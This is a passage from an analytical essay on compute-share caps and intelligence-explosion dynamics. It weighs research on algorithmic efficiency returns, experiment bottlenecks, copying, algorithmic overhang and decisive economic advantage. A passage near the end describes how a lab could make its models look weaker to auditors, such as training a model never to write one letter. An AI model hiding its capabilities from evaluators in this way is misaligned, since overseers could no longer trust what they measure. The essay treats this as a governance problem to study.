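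Cotra later estimated that AI multiplies Anthropic's research labour about tenfold. Spread over the 31 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5.2, that is about 7% a point, which doesn't raise the earlier figure. And if k is 4, the threshold rises to 25%. These per-point gains are long-run averages, though, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been increasing.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds the question much closer to even. Its model requires both that AI take over research tasks quickly enough and that the research output of each chip grow quickly enough. If AI becomes very efficient but can do only some of the tasks, the remaining human work limits progress. If AI can do more tasks but no more efficiently, a lab only spreads the same chips over more work.

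Tadepalli calculates a return for each requirement, and both must exceed 1. For the first, he uses METR's time horizons and the time people take to do METR's test tasks. These suggest that each time the time horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The return is 3.45. For the second, he divides the growth of efficiency (0.92 natural-log units a year) by the growth of research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07. When he varies the inputs over the range of published estimates, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability because the data are too poor. Most of the uncertainty he can trace to a single input comes from how fast efficiency is growing.

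### Experiments and scale

Tadepalli's model leaves out labs' need for compute to run experiments, which may be the most important limit on a capped actor. In the production function, doubling labour alone makes research only 1.46 times as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8, so an r of 1.07 is far too low. With ρ at −1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, so the acceleration ends whatever r is.

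But better algorithms may also reduce the compute that experiments need. If each doubling of efficiency lets a lab learn the same amount from an experiment with half the compute, experiments stop being a bottleneck and the threshold returns to 1. Experiments remain a bottleneck if the lab can learn what it needs only from runs close to full size. Whether a cap would prevent runaway progress therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, which is still unsettled.

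Some evidence suggests that running more AI researchers brings limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers continued to produce improvements. The test covers one narrow problem, and the agents' results come from a single run.

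Some algorithms improve efficiency more at larger scales, which is another reason to expect slower progress at fixed compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, which implied that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, or 3.5× a year. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, or 1.9× a year, and even that would have come almost entirely from the Transformer. At 1.9× a year, a capped leader's methods would need to be almost three years ahead to give it a private multiplier of 6.

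Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that these algorithms weaken the case for runaway progress but thinks the effect is small. He argues that labs overstate efficiency gains when they compare training runs of different sizes. In an invented example, a lab trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. Part of that gain depends on the larger run. At 10^25 FLOP, the new methods do as well as the old ones would with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that labs make such comparisons every few months, and compute grows little in that time, so the exaggeration is modest.

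This is a good reason not to apply the drop from 21,400 to 155 directly to labs' current figures, but it is less conclusive when r is close to 1. In Davidson's example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would take r from 1.07 to 0.81. The full correction would be too large, because Tadepalli's estimate already draws partly on a measure that excludes gains from scale. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the comparison, since only they can make it.

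Past progress may also have depended on scale because labs were increasing their compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lab short of compute has no reason to look for methods that work only in very large runs, and couldn't test them. If compute were limited for a long time, researchers might turn to methods that improve small runs, as academic groups already do. Under a cap on share, every actor's compute would still grow with the world total, so methods that depend on scale would keep improving for all of them.

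### Can rivals copy fast enough?

Leaks and copying would still work under a cap, and rivals would have more chips to use what they learned on. But copying limits how many months behind they are, and if progress accelerates, the same number of months leaves them further behind in efficiency. In the example with r at 2, the leader's efficiency doubles in a month by the end of the first year. A rival that needs three months to train a model with a new method would miss several doublings in that time. To stay within a factor of two of the leader, it would have to copy everything within a month.

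AI might speed up copying too. A rival with AI systems capable of research could work out a method from fewer hints, and thieves could take the leader's code or the model itself. The leader's advantage therefore depends heavily on whether copying time shrinks as fast as discovery time. There is no evidence on this yet, because the recorded copying times come from a period when people did most of the work.

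A cap could also make the leader more secretive. Below the cap, a lab that sells access to its best model can spend the revenue on more chips. At the cap, extra revenue can pay for staff and data but not for more compute, and every chip serving customers is unavailable for research. A lab that used two-thirds of its compute for R&D could increase its R&D compute by half if it stopped selling access. Its methods would improve 1.2 times as fast, and its rivals could no longer train on its models' answers. Investors would object, and the lab might need the revenue to pay for the chips it already has, but a state with its own AI project might not care about investors or revenue.

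### Algorithms that pile up unused

A cap may also create risks if somebody later breaks it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine OpenAI's suggestion that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. They argue that unless the agreement also limits algorithmic progress, labs will build up an "overhang" of better algorithms that they aren't allowed to use fully. Other actors could steal these algorithms, and a company that broke the agreement could use them to return quickly to near the old trend.

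Suppose such a limit holds the best models at the same level for a year while algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold. A lab that then defects, using as much training compute as before, could gain 12 points with its next model. A thief with a sixth of the lab's compute could match the best existing models straight away.

A cap on share should cause less of this, because actors can use their best methods as soon as they have them. Only methods that need larger runs than the cap allows would go unused. An actor that went from 20% of compute back to 60% could triple the size of its training runs, which is worth 7 points at k = 6.5, plus whatever those methods added. It would first have to get the chips, which are much harder to steal than an algorithm. A cap on run size is easier to break, since an actor with a large fleet already has the chips for a bigger run.

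The size of the jump is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a lab that resumes larger training runs would catch up to where it would have been without a limit, or only return to its old rate of progress. The jump would be smaller if labs had to solve engineering problems at each new size, as they might. Larsen and colleagues add that nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. They still favour a limit because it gains time and because governments might lift it gradually or never.

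Their concern is how fast AI advances overall. For the balance between actors, who has the unused algorithms matters more. If all five actors have the same ones and the cap ends, they all advance together. If only one has them, or if one breaks the cap while the others obey it, using them gives that actor a lead.

### When does a lead become decisive?

A large lead isn't decisive if rivals can close it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models when a head start in advanced AI fades and when it grows. The model describes two competing economies, not labs, but it helps show which routes to dominance a compute cap would block.

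It tracks the gaps between leader and follower in the quality of their AI, in how widely they deploy it and in their hardware. When hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change as follows:

change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × quality gap + d × deployment gap

Here a and d are negative if the follower tends to catch up. The term b measures how much a country learns from using AI, and c measures how strongly better AI leads to wider use. Both gaps eventually close if a + d is negative and a × d is greater than b × c. For example, if each gap would shrink by about 20% a year without the other, a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.3, b × c is 0.09, so the gaps grow.

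An advantage can therefore become permanent without runaway AI research. The leader deploys more AI, learns from it, earns more and buys more hardware, which lets it deploy still more. A binding cap on compute share would interrupt this sequence. In Sytsma's equations, hardware limits how much of its planned deployment a country can achieve. If both sides have equal hardware, the leader learns no more from deployment than the follower, and its income can't buy a larger share of chips. The quality gap then grows only if a is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up the leader's own research by more than imitation helps the follower, and a cap has little effect on the value of a.

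Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations in which the leader's initial advantage lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gaps closed in about a fifth of them, however long the advantage lasted. A longer advantage mostly made the outcome more extreme. With a 3-month advantage, the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years in 39–46% of simulations, depending on how fast investment responded. With a 24-month advantage, it did so in 58–62%. In 96% of these extreme cases, a was positive.

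These percentages mostly reflect the ranges that Sytsma chose. He drew values of a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the range alone made a positive in five-eighths of the simulations. The upper limit depends on the assumption that a quarter of an AI-driven speed-up stays private after imitation. At the lower limit, a quality gap would take more than two years to halve, whereas leading labs have matched each other's methods in months. Whole economies may well catch up more slowly than labs do, but no simulation includes a follower as fast as those labs.

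The finding about timing probably depends less on those ranges. Sytsma tested what happened if the follower acted only after the leader was five times as rich. The strongest package of restrictions, which held back both the leader's AI progress and its hardware, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases where a was negative but in only 12% of those where it was positive. By the same logic, a cap imposed after AI research has started to accelerate itself would have little effect.

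A brief lead might also be decisive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that very fast progress could give political elites a temporary surge in power, which they could use to capture institutions. Similarly, an actor six months ahead in offensive cyber capabilities might use that time to cripple its rivals' data centres. Sytsma's model does not include such acts. Assuming recent copying times, a cap would leave leads of 3 to 5 points. These look too small for economic dominance, but nobody knows how small a lead must be to remove the danger of such acts.

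### What could be added to a cap

A cap on compute doesn't limit the private multiplier, so governments would need a way to measure it. The most direct way is to test each actor's best models, including those it hasn't released. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared dataset for measuring the pretraining loss of every lab's models. But a lab could deliberately make its models look weaker. For example, a model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite measured loss, although it would be almost as capable as before. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. They would then know the lab's most valuable secrets and could leak them.

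Tests show a lead only after it exists, but disclosure about AI-led research could give earlier warning. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide R&D spending between people, data, experiments and inference, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Rivals could learn from some of this, and labs have already withheld evidence of this kind. One of the easier suggestions, which would reveal almost nothing to rivals, is for labs to ask their research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The answers would give a rough estimate of ρ.

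A government could go further and limit algorithmic research itself. In Tadepalli's model, holding the return on efficiency at or below 1 rules out runaway progress, however capable AI becomes. That would mean lowering the return by 6% from his central estimate of 1.07, or by 60% from the top of his range, 2.52, so a regulator wouldn't know how strict to be. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances frontier AI, which they note only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and inspections of the methods used in permitted training runs. Such a ban would severely restrict science, and an actor could break it with far less equipment than a secret data centre needs.

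Forethought's analysis suggests that such a ban would add less to a fixed cap on run size than its supporters believe, because many past gains depended on runs getting larger. A ban would be harder to sustain under a cap on share, because compute would keep growing and scale-dependent methods get easier to notice as runs grow. For example, if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat the older designs by a wide margin.

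Sharing methods would directly limit the private multiplier. If every actor had to hand over its discoveries every three months, and efficiency grew 6× a year, no private multiplier could exceed about 1.6, or 3 points at k = 6.5. But labs would have less reason to pay for research that their rivals would get for nothing. They would also be tempted to hold back their best ideas, and inspectors would struggle to prove that they had. Shared methods would also spread more easily to hidden clusters outside the cap.

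All of these measures give more power to whoever enforces them. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that poorly designed compute governance can threaten privacy, harm the economy and centralise power. An agency that could inspect every lab's chips, unreleased models and algorithms would know more about frontier AI than any single lab. If one government controlled that agency and also had its own AI project, the agency could help that government gain the decisive lead the measures were meant to prevent.
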